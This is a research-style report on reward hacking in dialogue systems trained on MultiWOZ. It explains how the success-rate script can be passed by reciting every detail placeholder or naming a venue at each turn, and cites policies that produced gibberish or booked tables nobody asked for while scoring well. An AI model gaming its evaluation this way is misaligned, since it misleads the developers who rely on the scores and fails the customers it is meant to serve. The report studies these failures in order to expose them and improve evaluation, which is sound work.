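# Reward hacking in learned dialogue policies: why a low BLEU score beside high task success can signal a gamed objective

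## Task-oriented dialogue, its training and the idea of a gamed objective

A task-oriented dialogue system helps a user, through conversation, reach a specific goal such as booking a hotel room or finding a train. Researchers mostly grade these systems with programs. One program checks whether the replies over a whole dialogue contained what the user needed, and the share of dialogues that pass is the success rate. Another computes BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences in a reply also occur in a human clerk's reply at the same point.

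Task success and BLEU scores can move in opposite directions. In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a system directly on the success check. Its success rate rose from 60.96% to 79.07%, close to the 82.3% that the human clerks' replies get. Its BLEU score fell from 18.9 to 1.4 out of 100, and its replies no longer resembled natural language. Replies that customers cannot understand would not satisfy four in five of them, so the success rate must have been measuring something other than customer satisfaction.

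### From the user's goal to a reply

The standard benchmark for this kind of system is *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018), a set of 10,438 written conversations collected from 1,249 crowd workers. Some workers played tourists in Cambridge and others played clerks at an information centre. The conversations cover seven domains: restaurants, hotels, attractions, trains, taxis, hospitals and the police. Most involve at least two, as when a tourist wants a hotel and then a restaurant in the same part of town.

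Each tourist worked from a written goal that a program had assembled at random. A goal contains constraints, which narrow the search (a price range, a part of town), and often requests for details such as a phone number or a booking reference. *Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented dialogue* (Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong, 2021) gives a short example. The tourist needs a train from Cambridge to Broxbourne on a Sunday, leaving after 09:00, with tickets for eight people. The tourist opens with the destination and the time, and the clerk asks which day. When the tourist answers, the clerk offers a particular train, gives its departure time and asks whether to book it. The tourist says yes and asks for eight tickets. The clerk confirms the tickets and gives a reference number. The tourist thanks the clerk, who wishes them a good trip.

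The clerk works from a database of trains. After the user's first message, the clerk knows the destination and the earliest departure, and after the second, also the day. This running record of what the user has asked for is the dialogue state. The MultiWOZ clerks kept it by filling in a web form, and the form's contents served as the database query. An automatic system likewise updates the state, looks up the matching entries, decides what to do next (ask for the day, offer a train, book) and puts that into words. The part that decides what to say or do is the dialogue policy. In the systems most relevant to this report, one neural network both makes the decision and writes the sentence, so training the policy also changes the language.

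The network usually writes placeholders instead of actual values such as train numbers. In the processed data, the clerk's offer reads "[value_id] leaves at [value_leave]", and a reply in this form is called a delexicalised reply. One sentence pattern can then cover every train in the database, and, as Nekvinda and Dušek (2021) point out in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, a slip in a venue's name cannot affect the score. But the standard programs then grade text that no customer would ever read. Putting the values back requires another program, and only four of the twelve systems whose source code Nekvinda and Dušek had included one.

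Scores on MultiWOZ come from two settings that are easily confused. In the context-to-response setting, the network receives the conversation so far and the true dialogue state, as recorded on the clerk's form, and only has to produce the next reply. Budzianowski and colleagues designed the task this way so that errors in tracking the state would not affect the comparison of replies. In the harder end-to-end setting, the system has to work out the state from the user's words and query the database with its own version, even if that version is wrong. One system that Ramachandran and colleagues built passes the success check in 87.3% of dialogues when it has the true state and in 76.1% end to end.

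The experiment with the 79% success rate used the context-to-response setting. The tourist's lines are fixed in that setting and in most end-to-end testing on the recorded corpus. If the system answers a request for a Sunday train with gibberish, the tourist still agrees to the booking in the next line, because that is what the transcript contains. A real customer would have asked what the reply meant, or left. An unusable reply therefore doesn't hurt the system later in the conversation, and only the scoring programs can penalize it.

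### Imitation, then reward

Training normally has two stages. In the first, the network learns to imitate the clerks. Write $c$ for the context at some point in a recorded conversation, $x$ for the clerk's reply there, and $\theta$ for the network's adjustable parameters. Training searches for the parameters that maximise

$$\mathcal{L}_{SL}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,c}\left[\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\right],$$

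the average log probability that the network assigns to what the clerk really wrote. The model at the end of this stage is the supervised checkpoint. The one that Budzianowski and colleagues published with the dataset had a BLEU score of 18.9 and a success rate of 60.96%. Its inform rate, the share of dialogues in which the system offered an entity that meets the user's constraints, was 71.33%. (The success rate is stricter: a dialogue must pass the inform test and also mention every detail the user asked for.) These are the figures from which Zhao and colleagues started.

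Ramachandran and colleagues complain that imitation gives every turn equal weight. In the Broxbourne conversation, whether the tourist gets what they came for depends on the turn that books the tickets, not on the closing pleasantry. Yet goodbyes appear in almost every conversation, so they take up a good deal of a network's imitation training. The second stage is meant to fix this by rewarding results.

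It does so with a policy gradient, a training method that makes sampled choices more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. The basic version is the REINFORCE algorithm. The system writes replies by sampling words from its own probabilities, a program scores the outcome, and the parameters then move in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\sum_{t}\sum_{j} R_{tj}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(w_{tj}\mid w_{<tj},c_t)\right].$$

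Here $J(\theta)$ is the expected reward, which training is meant to raise, and $w_{tj}$ is the $j$-th word of the reply at turn $t$. Moving the parameters along the gradient of the log probability makes that word more likely in that context, and $R_{tj}$ sets the size and sign of the move. $R_{tj}$ is the reward that came after the word, usually with later rewards slightly discounted and a baseline subtracted so that better-than-usual outcomes count as positive and worse-than-usual ones as negative.

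Suppose the program gives a reward of 1 for a dialogue that passes the success check and 0 for one that fails, the baseline is 0.6, and there is no discounting. Every word the system wrote in a passing dialogue then gets a push of +0.4, and every word in a failing one gets −0.6. The push is the same for the placeholder that made the dialogue pass, the "goodbye" at the end, and a placeholder repeated three times. Across many thousands of samples, the pushes on irrelevant words roughly cancel out, and the system learns to write whatever makes dialogues pass the check more often.

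Only the first formula includes the clerks' replies. In the second stage, the system's use of human language depends entirely on what it learned in supervised training, and nothing in the reward preserves that learning. If a garbled reply earns the task reward more often than a grammatical one, REINFORCE will shift the policy towards the garbled one. Many trainers add something to preserve the language, but it has to come from outside the task reward.

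### What counts as gaming

Reward hacking, also called reward gaming, means scoring well on the stated objective while failing at what its designers wanted. The first formal treatment circulates as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* and appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2022 as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.

In that work Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, start from two reward functions. The designers care about the true reward but can only optimise a proxy for it. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected proxy reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

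$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. Leaving something out of a proxy does not always make it hackable, however. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe, provided the robot simply picks which rooms to clean.

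For a dialogue policy trained on task success, the proxy is the output of the success check, run over delexicalised replies. The true reward is whether those replies could have given a customer with that goal what they needed, which nobody measures during training. The check is imperfect even on human conversations. Budzianowski and colleagues admitted only fully successful dialogues to the test set, but the clerks' replies score 82.3%, so the check fails more than one in six dialogues in which the clerk did the job. These false failures make it harder to compare systems. False passes are more dangerous, because a policy gradient will reinforce a dialogue that passes without helping anyone if the policy produces one during training. The supervised checkpoint and the policy with a BLEU score of 1.4 seem to fit the definition's description of a pair of policies. Success rose by 18 points from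 the first to the second, while usefulness very probably fell.

The definition is very easy to satisfy, though. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random among actions), a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. No practical success check will rank every conceivable policy as customers would, so every such check is hackable. This is a fact about the reward and doesn't show whether any given policy has exploited it. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict, and that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition is also symmetric, so it counts the harmless case of a helpful reply that fails the check.

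To accuse a particular policy one needs a threshold, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, supply one. They compare everything with a base policy. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy ends up with less true reward than the base policy had:

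$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{base}},R),$$

where $R$ is the true reward. One of their cases is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars can influence the flow. With ordinary human driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, so speed is a sensible proxy. A policy that optimises it blocks the on-ramps, which lets the motorway run fast while the cars on the ramps never arrive. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and describes it as less strict than the earlier one.

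This version of the definition suits dialogue well because the supervised checkpoint is an obvious base policy. When the checkpoint prints a phone-number placeholder, it usually does so in a sentence that offers the number, so passing the check presumably correlates with being useful. Training on the check can remove this correlation, because the policy is rewarded for the placeholder with or without the sentence. However, because the checkpoint is the threshold, a policy that books tickets before the customer has agreed is not hacking if it still serves more customers than the checkpoint did, even though its designers might well object to it.

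### Low BLEU as a warning sign

The practical difficulty is that nobody has measured the true reward. BLEU is a useful signal because it is easy to compute, researchers already report it, and training that rewards only task success does not optimize for it. If a policy passes the success check in a way no clerk would, its wording should drift away from the clerks', and BLEU should drop.

Zhao and colleagues read the replies of their word-by-word policy and concluded that it had learned to fool the evaluation script, but their conclusion covered only that policy. Ramachandran and colleagues made the general claim in March 2021. Discussing odd behaviour in their own systems, they wrote that a low BLEU score together with fairly high inform and success rates "might indicate" a greedy agent, meaning one that books a service before it has the necessary details or the user's consent. They added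 that the cause could also be replies that are malformed or lack diversity.

A year later, Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong (2022), in *[CASPI] Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented Dialogue*, kept the cautious sentence but added a firmer one elsewhere, saying that low BLEU is a "good indicator" of reward hacking. They were criticising LAVA, a rival system trained with the success rate as its reward, which had 81.8% success, a BLEU score of 12.03 and poor ratings from human judges. They said only that they suspected LAVA of exploiting gaps in the reward.

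This is weak evidence for a general rule. A BLEU score of 12 is much closer to the 15.01 reported in the same table for SimpleTOD, a system that treats dialogue as plain language modelling, than it is to 1.4. Neither version of the paper gives a score below which a policy should be suspected, or reports how many low-scoring policies turned out on inspection to be greedy. The list of other causes also treats malformed replies as an alternative to greedy behaviour, although in the 2019 experiment the policy got past the check by producing malformed replies.

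So the claim is best treated as a hypothesis. It would count against the claim if policies with low BLEU and high success turned out to give adequate replies, or if policies gamed the success check in fluent, clerk-like sentences without lowering their BLEU scores.

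## How inform and success rates are computed, and what they leave unchecked

Inform and success rates come from a keyword search. A program scans each reply for certain placeholders, queries a database when it finds one for a venue's name, and compares what it has collected with the user's goal after the dialogue ends. It does not analyze the text in any other way.

Evaluations of earlier, single-domain systems looked up one entity at the end of each dialogue. Nekvinda and Dušek explain that this is not enough for MultiWOZ, where several domains interleave. Budzianowski and colleagues instead apply the inform and success tests to every domain in the user's goal, judging each by the last entity the system offered in that domain, and a dialogue has to pass in all of them.

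### The check, step by step

Research groups have written their own versions of this check. One is *metric.py*, the evaluation script for a system called LABES, and three other well-known systems use very similar scripts. For each dialogue, *metric.py* does the following.

1. It works out which domain each reply belongs to, such as hotels.
2. It searches the reply for a placeholder that stands for a venue's name or a train's ID. If it finds one, it queries the database with the dialogue state at that turn and stores the matching entries as the system's offer in that domain. Later offers replace earlier ones.
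3. It searches the same reply for five other placeholders (phone number, address, postcode, booking reference, train ID) and ticks off any that it finds.
4. After the last turn it queries the database again, now with the constraints from the user's written goal. A domain passes the inform test if the stored offer agrees with the result.
5. If every domain has passed, it compares the ticked details with the requested ones. The dialogue is a success if no requested detail is missing.

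Taxi, police and hospital domains pass the inform test automatically, as does any domain where the goal already names the venue. A train domain passes without an offer if the user didn't need the train's ID. The police and hospital exemptions make no difference in practice because neither domain occurs in the test set, according to *Multi-Domain Wizard-of-Oz dataset (MultiWOZ)*, the documentation that accompanies the data.

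In symbols, let $O_d$ be the stored offer in domain $d$, $G_d$ the set of database entries that satisfy the goal, $Q_d$ the requested details and $P_d$ the details ticked so far. In a strict version of the check, and leaving the exemptions aside,

$$\text{inform}=1 \iff O_d\neq\varnothing\ \text{and}\ O_d\subseteq G_d\ \text{for every } d,$$

$$\text{success}=1 \iff \text{inform}=1\ \text{and}\ Q_d\subseteq P_d\ \text{for every } d.$$

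The set $P_d$ can only grow during a dialogue, and the second line does not limit its size. An extra phone number or postcode can therefore turn a failure into a success, but never the reverse.

The system writes a name placeholder instead of picking a hotel, and the script fills in the candidates by querying the database with the dialogue state. In the context-to-response setting, that state comes from the human clerk's form, so the inform rate mostly measures whether the system wrote a name placeholder when the clerk's form was already complete.

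### Three policies scored by hand

Suppose a tourist's goal is to find a cheap hotel in the north of the city and get its phone number. The database has four hotels. Ash and Birch are cheap and in the north, Cedar is cheap but in the south, and Dene is in the north but expensive. The goal set is Ash and Birch.

In the recorded conversation, the tourist asks for a cheap hotel and the human clerk asks which part of town. The tourist says the north, and the clerk recommends Ash. The tourist likes the suggestion and asks for the phone number. The clerk gives it, and the tourist says goodbye. The dialogue state contains only the price after the tourist's first message, and both price and area from the second message on.

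Suppose three policies each take the clerk's place and reply at the same four points. The good clerk does what the human did, writing [hotel_name] in the second reply and [hotel_phone] in the third. The forgetful clerk does the same, except that its third reply offers to make a booking and omits [hotel_phone]. The reciter gives the same reply at all four points, even to the goodbye: "[hotel_name] [hotel_address] [hotel_postcode] [hotel_phone] [hotel_reference]".

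The reciter's first reply names a hotel when the state contains only "cheap", so the stored offer is Ash, Birch and Cedar, which would be wrong if the dialogue ended there. When the second reply names a hotel, the state also includes the north, so the offer becomes Ash and Birch. The next two replies leave it unchanged. The script counts the phone number as provided at the first turn, before the tourist has heard of any hotel. It also counts the address and postcode, and it ignores the booking reference because the record contains no booking.

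| Policy | Offer at the end | Details ticked | Inform | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good clerk | Ash, Birch | phone | pass | pass |
| Forgetful clerk | Ash, Birch | none | pass | fail |
| Reciter | Ash, Birch | phone, address, postcode | pass | pass |

(The exact code of *metric.py* replaces a stored offer only if the new search returns an entry that the old one lacked. Cedar would therefore stay in the reciter's offer. The reciter would still pass, because that script only requires some overlap with the goal set.)

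Unlike the reciter, a fourth policy, the careful clerk, uses its second reply to ask whether the tourist needs parking. The question is sensible, but the transcript is fixed, and the tourist's next line asks for the phone number of a hotel the clerk hasn't named yet. The natural reply, "The number is [hotel_phone]", contains no name placeholder, so the script records no offer and the dialogue fails both tests. Nekvinda and Dušek note in a footnote that a system in practice has to hit "the single suitable turn", because it always replies to the recorded context. A policy that names a venue at every turn always hits that turn, so it passes the inform test unless the recorded state disagrees with the goal.

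Zhou, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Resource Constrained Dialog Policy Learning via Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming*, trained a system called DILOG on a single restaurant conversation. DILOG learned logical rules for choosing actions, and templates turned its actions into text. The researchers then changed the templates so that every reply giving information about a venue included its phone number, postcode and address. The success rate then rose from 60.41% to 91.30% on restaurants and from 16.16% to 90.15% on attractions. Over the whole test set it reached 90.20%, compared with 77.9% for DAMD, a leading neural system trained on the full dataset.

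The policy that chose DILOG's actions did not change. Zhou and colleagues concluded that inform and success are incomplete metrics that "do not penalize false positives", which seems right. Their results also show that reciting details can raise the success rate only as far as the inform rate. A plain neural network trained on the same conversation passed the inform test in only about 22% of attraction dialogues, and the same instruction raised its success rate from 6.06% to 17.42%.

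### What else can pass

The reciter shows that grammar doesn't affect the score. Neither does relevance, since the phone number counts whether or not anyone has asked for it. Repetition isn't penalized either. A comment in *metric.py* records the assumption that a system doesn't give a phone number or address twice, but the code doesn't check this.

The list of five details leaves out much of what tourists want to know. If the goal includes a museum's entrance fee or the length of a train journey, the script drops that request before scoring begins. For trains, it keeps only the ID and the booking reference. According to another comment in the code, the five were chosen because they are the ones "that can be easily delexicalized".

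The script checks bookings even less. It reads the booking part of the goal, which includes details such as the day and the number of people, but never compares it with anything. A table for two on Monday counts the same as a table for eight on Sunday, as long as a reference-number placeholder appears. This placeholder counts only when a flag shows that a booking was possible or had gone through, whereas placeholders for other details count at any turn. But the flag doesn't depend on whether the user agreed to the booking. Nekvinda and Dušek also found that some systems take the flag from the human annotations during evaluation, while others ignore it and behave randomly.

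Nekvinda and Dušek explain the calculation with a dialogue that also illustrates several of these gaps. The replies come from UBAR, a system built on the language model GPT-2. The tourist wants a cheap Chinese restaurant, its address and its postcode. In the transcript, the human clerk suggests a restaurant called Charlie Chan and offers to book it. UBAR instead says how many restaurants there are and asks which area the tourist prefers. The tourist's next line is fixed by the transcript, so it accepts a booking that UBAR never offered and asks for the address. UBAR replies that it has booked a restaurant, though nobody has mentioned a day, a time or a number of people. The tourist then says there is no need to book and asks for the postcode and the area, which UBAR supplies.

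This dialogue counts as a success because the restaurants on offer at the end all lie inside the goal set, and the address and postcode have both appeared. The booking doesn't affect the score, although the tourist didn't want it and a live customer would have had to cancel it. Some of the confusion comes from splicing UBAR's replies into a conversation between two other people. The tourist had just said "go ahead and book it", and the area in the dialogue state came from the human clerk's suggestion, since neither the tourist nor UBAR had mentioned the city centre.

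### The same systems under one script

Published success rates also depend on details of the scoring script that most readers never see. Nekvinda and Dušek used a single implementation to score the outputs of 13 systems, seven that were end-to-end and six that used the true dialogue state.

One source of disagreement was the fourth step of the check, which tests whether the stored offer agrees with the goal. The original MultiWOZ code picks one search result at random and tests whether it satisfies the goal. Other scripts keep all the results and either accept any overlap with the goal set (intersection matching) or require every result to satisfy the goal (subset matching). Suppose the good clerk had named a hotel only once, when the state said just "cheap". The stored offer would be Ash, Birch and Cedar. Random sampling would pass it two times in three, intersection matching would always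 pass it, and subset matching would always fail it.

Nekvinda and Dušek used subset matching for their main results. They also computed lenient scores with intersection matching. For these, they took the active domain from the human annotations and ignored the other search constraints whenever the state contained a venue name or train ID. The table gives their figures, in per cent, for five systems and for the human clerks' replies.

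| Replies from | Inform, reported | Inform, recomputed | Inform, lenient | Success, reported | Success, recomputed | Success, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMD | 76.3 | 57.9 | 73.7 | 60.4 | 47.6 | 63.0 |
| UBAR | 95.7 | 83.4 | 88.6 | 81.8 | 70.3 | 75.0 |
| UniConv | 84.7 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 76.3 | 58.7 | 60.1 |
| SFN | 82.7 | 93.4 | 96.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 | 87.0 |
| LAVA | 97.5 | 95.9 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 93.5 | 95.9 |
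| Human clerks | – | 93.7 | 97.9 | – | 90.9 | 96.6 |

DAMD loses 18 points of inform rate under the strict script and recovers most of them under the lenient one. Nekvinda and Dušek take this to mean that DAMD is poor at tracking what the user wants, and that lenient scoring hides it. The transcript often already contains the venue's name because the human clerk mentioned it, and a search by name alone finds the right place even when the system has the price or area wrong. UBAR's reported scores were high because its evaluation used some of the true annotations. UniConv, which writes out its intended actions alongside each reply, loses almost 18 points on both inform and success, and the lenient script recovers few of them.

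Some of the errors lowered the reported scores. SFN, which uses reinforcement learning, gains about ten points on each measure when rescored with a common script. UniConv's reported success rate was four points higher than SFN's, but under the common script it is almost 24 points lower.

A gap of five or ten points between two papers' success rates is therefore poor evidence that one policy is better, or that one has learned to game the check. Differences between scripts produce gaps of that size on their own. LAVA is in a different position. All three of its success rates are between 93% and 96%, so lenient scoring doesn't explain them. (The 81.8% that Ramachandran and colleagues cited for LAVA is its score in the harder end-to-end setting.)

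### Scoring above the human clerks

Under the strict script, LAVA scores higher than the human clerks on both inform (95.9% against 93.7%) and success (93.5% against 90.9%). These scores don't show that LAVA gave better service, because the clerks succeeded in every test conversation and the script wrongly marked about 9% of those conversations as failures.

The size of those mistakes also depends on the script. Human replies had a success rate of 82.3% in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, while Nekvinda and Dušek report 90.9% with a strict script and 96.6% with a lenient one. Humans lead LAVA by 0.7 points under the lenient script, but LAVA leads by 2.6 points under the strict one. That lead amounts to 26 dialogues in a test set of 1,000, and those extra passes must come from dialogues where the clerk did the job but the script did not count it.

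The success check can miss a good reply because of a labeling error. In one of the recorded conversations, a clerk gives the address and postcode of the Cafe Jello Gallery, which is an attraction, but the version of the data prepared for LAVA replaces the postcode with the placeholder [restaurant_postcode]. A script that takes the domain from the placeholder would miss the postcode. Unlike a human clerk, a policy trained on the success check can adapt to such errors, because any wording that the check counts more reliably will earn more reward.

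Two of LAVA's replies suggest what such wording looks like. Nekvinda and Dušek print the output of all 13 systems at two points in different conversations. In one, a tourist researching plant life asks for more information about the university's botanic gardens, and LAVA reasonably responds with the name, address, postcode and phone number. In the other, a tourist wants an expensive, central restaurant with any cuisine. LAVA's reply is word for word the same, apart from a "the" at the beginning, and doesn't mention the price or the area. The human clerk had said how many such restaurants there were, recommended one and described its food.

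Both LAVA replies are grammatical, and a customer could use either of them. They are a long way from the gibberish that Zhao and colleagues got from their word-by-word policy, and two replies can't establish a habit. But they are what one would expect from a policy that had learned to name a venue and list its details whenever possible. A success rate above the human one is a good reason to go and read the transcripts. A rate slightly below it is no reassurance either, given that DILOG got to 90.2% with a single conversation and one added instruction. (Its script was different, so the comparison with 90.9% is only rough.)

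### Penalising excess

The obvious repair is to make unrequested details cost something. Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019), in *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, and Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy with Opposite Agent Awareness*, report an F1 score for informing. It combines recall, the share of requested details that the system gave, with precision, the share of given details that the user had requested:

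$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

In the hotel example, the good clerk has a precision and recall of 1, so F1 is 1. The forgetful clerk gives no details and gets 0. The reciter gives four kinds of detail when the tourist requested one, so its recall is 1, its precision is 0.25, and its F1 is 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. Zhang and colleagues say they use F1 because a policy that greedily recites everything can't score well on it.

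However, both works leave the penalty out of their definition of success and count a dialogue as successful if recall is 1 and the bookings are right, whatever the precision. Zhang and colleagues trained their policy with a large reward for success and a small deduction for each turn. That reward still doesn't penalize extra information, and giving every detail at once might even increase the reward, since it can save a turn.

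F1 also scores human clerks poorly. Zhang and colleagues report an F1 of 66.89 for human conversations and 91.68 for the trained policy. The policy also has a higher success rate (81.6% against 75.0%), but it booked matching entities far less reliably (79.62% against 95.29%). The paper doesn't break down the human F1 into precision and recall, but it is probably low partly because clerks volunteer information. In a sample conversation that Nekvinda and Dušek reproduce, a tourist asks for information on Queens' College and the clerk gives the area, street, postcode, phone number and entrance fee. If the tourist's goal listed only the postcode, most of that answer would count as error. F1 therefore doesn't measure good service any more than the success rate does, though it would catch a policy that recites everything.

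Precision has to be computed on the finished reply. Zhou and colleagues proposed an F1 score for actions, which compares the system's chosen actions at each turn with the human clerk's. For attractions, the score was 54.24 both before and after they added the reciting instruction. The instruction acts on the templates, after the policy has chosen its actions, so the score couldn't detect the change. *metric.py* already contains a function that computes precision on the replies, by comparing the placeholders in the system's replies with those in the human ones. The script runs it for CamRest, a smaller dataset about restaurants, but not for MultiWOZ. Even this function counts each kind of detail once per dialogue, so a policy could repeat a requested phone number at every turn without lowering its score.

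### The case for success over BLEU

Not everyone thinks the success rate needs another metric to balance it. In *DORA*, Jeon and Lee (2021) describe a system that learns first by imitation and then by reinforcement on the success rate, and they argue against judging it by BLEU. They point out that the reference replies are what some human wrote, not the best possible replies for achieving the user's goal. They therefore find BLEU unconvincing for evaluating task-oriented dialogue, and say they aim to raise the inform rate and especially the success rate.

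BLEU is a poor measure of service, since a clerk could have worded almost any reply differently, and a customer who wants a train doesn't care how closely the system's phrasing follows a crowd worker's. But that doesn't make the success rate a good measure, and DORA's own experiments show how easily details alone can move it. DORA, like DILOG, uses a handwritten rule that requires the reply to include the phone number, address and postcode whenever the policy gives information about a hotel, restaurant or attraction. The DORA paper openly presents this as a way to improve task success on MultiWOZ. The rule raised DORA's success rate from 90.0% to 91.9% when the policy had learned from the success reward alone.

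In their main configuration, success was 92.0% both with and without the rule, probably because the trained policy was already giving those details. Reinforcement learning had raised this version's success rate from 74.6% to 92.0%, while its BLEU score fell from 15.35 to 12.70.

Jeon and Lee tested this more directly with another variant, which added a reward for actions that matched the human annotations. One version also deducted reward for each action that didn't match. On both releases of the dataset that they used, this version had the highest BLEU score of all their configurations, and no configuration had a lower success rate. On the older release, it got 88.9% success and a BLEU score of 13.94. Jeon and Lee believe that the deduction wrongly punished replies that were appropriate but absent from the annotations. They may well be right, and an unrequested phone number could be one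 of those appropriate extras. But when they applied the reciting rule to this version, its success rate rose to 90.6% and its BLEU score fell to 12.78. Adding three details that a customer may not have requested closed more than half of the gap in success rate between this version and the main configuration.

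## What BLEU measures in dialogue, and what a low score can mean

DORA's reciting rule lowered its BLEU score by about one point. Whether a change of that size matters depends on how BLEU works. Researchers at IBM designed it for translation rather than conversation. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) starts from the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. BLEU measures that closeness by counting the phrases they share.

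### The formula, and three replies to one question

An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ consecutive words, where placeholders and punctuation marks also count as words. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, BLEU takes the share of the n-grams in the system's replies that also occur in the reference replies:

$$p_n=\frac{\sum_i\sum_g \min\big(h(g,\hat r_i),\,h(g,r_i)\big)}{\sum_i\sum_g h(g,\hat r_i)}.$$

Here $\hat r_i$ is the system's $i$-th reply, $r_i$ is the reference reply at the same point, and $h(g,r)$ is the number of times the n-gram $g$ occurs in $r$. The minimum in the numerator is called clipping. If the reference contains a word once, a system gets credit for it once, however often it repeats the word. The four shares, or precisions, then go into a geometric mean:

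$$\text{BLEU}=100\cdot b\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},\qquad b=\min\left(1,\;e^{\,1-R/C}\right),$$

where $C$ is the total number of words in the system's replies and $R$ the total in the references. The factor $b$ is the brevity penalty. Without it, a system could get a high score by writing only the two or three words it was surest of.

Take the tourist who asks for the phone number of a cheap hotel in the north. Suppose the human clerk's reply was "the phone number is [hotel_phone] . would you like me to book it ?", which is 14 words long. Consider three other replies, each of 15 words:

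- a near copy: "the phone number is [hotel_phone] . would you like me to book a room ?"
- a paraphrase: "sure , you can reach them on [hotel_phone] . shall i make a reservation ?"
- the placeholder [hotel_phone], fifteen times in a row.

| Reply | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near copy | 13/15 | 11/14 | 10/13 | 9/12 | 79.2 |
| Paraphrase | 4/15 | 1/14 | 0/13 | 0/12 | 0 |
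| Repeated placeholder | 1/15 | 0/14 | 0/13 | 0/12 | 0 |

The paraphrase would serve the tourist as well as the near copy, but it gets the same score as gibberish. Its single-word precision is higher, but the geometric mean multiplies that by zero. Many implementations avoid zeros by smoothing the counts. If we add one to the numerator and denominator of every fraction from $p_2$ onwards, the paraphrase gets 11.8 and the repeated placeholder gets 7.0, which is still a gap of less than five points.

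Published scores pool the counts over a whole test set before taking the mean, which hides the zeros without removing the problem. In a test set of just two replies, both with the reference above, BLEU is 43.3 if the replies are the near copy and the paraphrase, and 40.3 if they are the near copy and the repeated placeholder. Replacing the helpful paraphrase with the useless placeholder lowers the score by three points, because the near copy supplies every match of three or four words in both cases.

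### One reference, many good replies

A Chinese sentence largely fixes what its English translation has to convey, so two competent translators will share many phrases. Under those conditions, BLEU closely tracked human ratings. Papineni and colleagues asked 20 people to rate how three systems and two human translators had translated 50 Chinese sentences. The correlation between BLEU and the ratings (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none) was 0.99 for judges who knew only English and 0.96 for bilingual judges.

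A conversation doesn't fix the next reply in this way. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, describe someone who suggests seeing a film. In the recorded conversation, the friend refuses and wants to do something active. A model instead accepts and mentions that the film about Turing is out. Both replies are reasonable, but they have no phrase in common, so the model's reply gets a BLEU score of 0. Researchers can reduce the problem by collecting several references for each context, and the Chinese test had two. MultiWOZ has only one, as Nekvinda and Dušek point out, although there are probably more valid replies to a customer than valid translations of a sentence.

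MTTOD, a system built on the language model T5, has an average BLEU score of 19.47 on MultiWOZ, which is a good result. Yet Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* that 64% of MTTOD's replies (4,686 of 7,372) score below 1. If 19.47 were a plain average over replies, the other 2,686 would have to average more than 50. The calculation differs slightly when counts are pooled across replies, but a minority of close matches still produces most of the score. Many of those matches are presumably stock phrases, such as goodbyes and offers of further help.

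If so, a policy could keep a respectable BLEU score by closing its conversations politely, whatever it wrote before that. The BLEU score of 1.4 that Zhao and colleagues reported then looks worse, because their policy had lost even the few points that almost any policy that still writes English should get for "thank you" and "anything else".

### Tests against human judgement

In the most often cited test, Liu and colleagues had 25 computer science volunteers rate, from 1 to 5, how appropriate replies were to 20 contexts from Twitter and 20 from Ubuntu technical support. Each context had five replies: one drawn at random, three chosen or written by models, and one written by a person. The rank correlation between BLEU and the ratings was 0.34 on Twitter and 0.12 on Ubuntu, where it was too small to distinguish from chance with 100 replies. When Liu and colleagues split the volunteers into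 two groups at random, the groups' ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.95 on both datasets.

Even the Twitter correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Only four replies had a BLEU score above one in a billion before smoothing, so the correlation came from the smoothing constant, which allowed some credit for one- and two-word matches. Length also affected the scores. When a reply was at least six words longer or shorter than the reference, the version of BLEU that counts only one- and two-word matches fell from 0.074 to 0.042 on a scale of 0 to 1, while the human ratings barely changed (2.66 against 2.57).

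These were open-ended conversations, and Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to do better on constrained tasks, where a separate module has already decided what to say and the system only has to word it. Sharma and colleagues tested this a year later in *Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation* (2017) and found positive correlations between automatic metrics and human scores on two task-oriented datasets. BLEU's rank correlations were the exception, although the result is often taken as a defence of BLEU. METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms and different forms of the same word, was the metric that consistently agreed with people. Sharma and colleagues add that the datasets were not very challenging, since a simple network could already produce high-quality replies.

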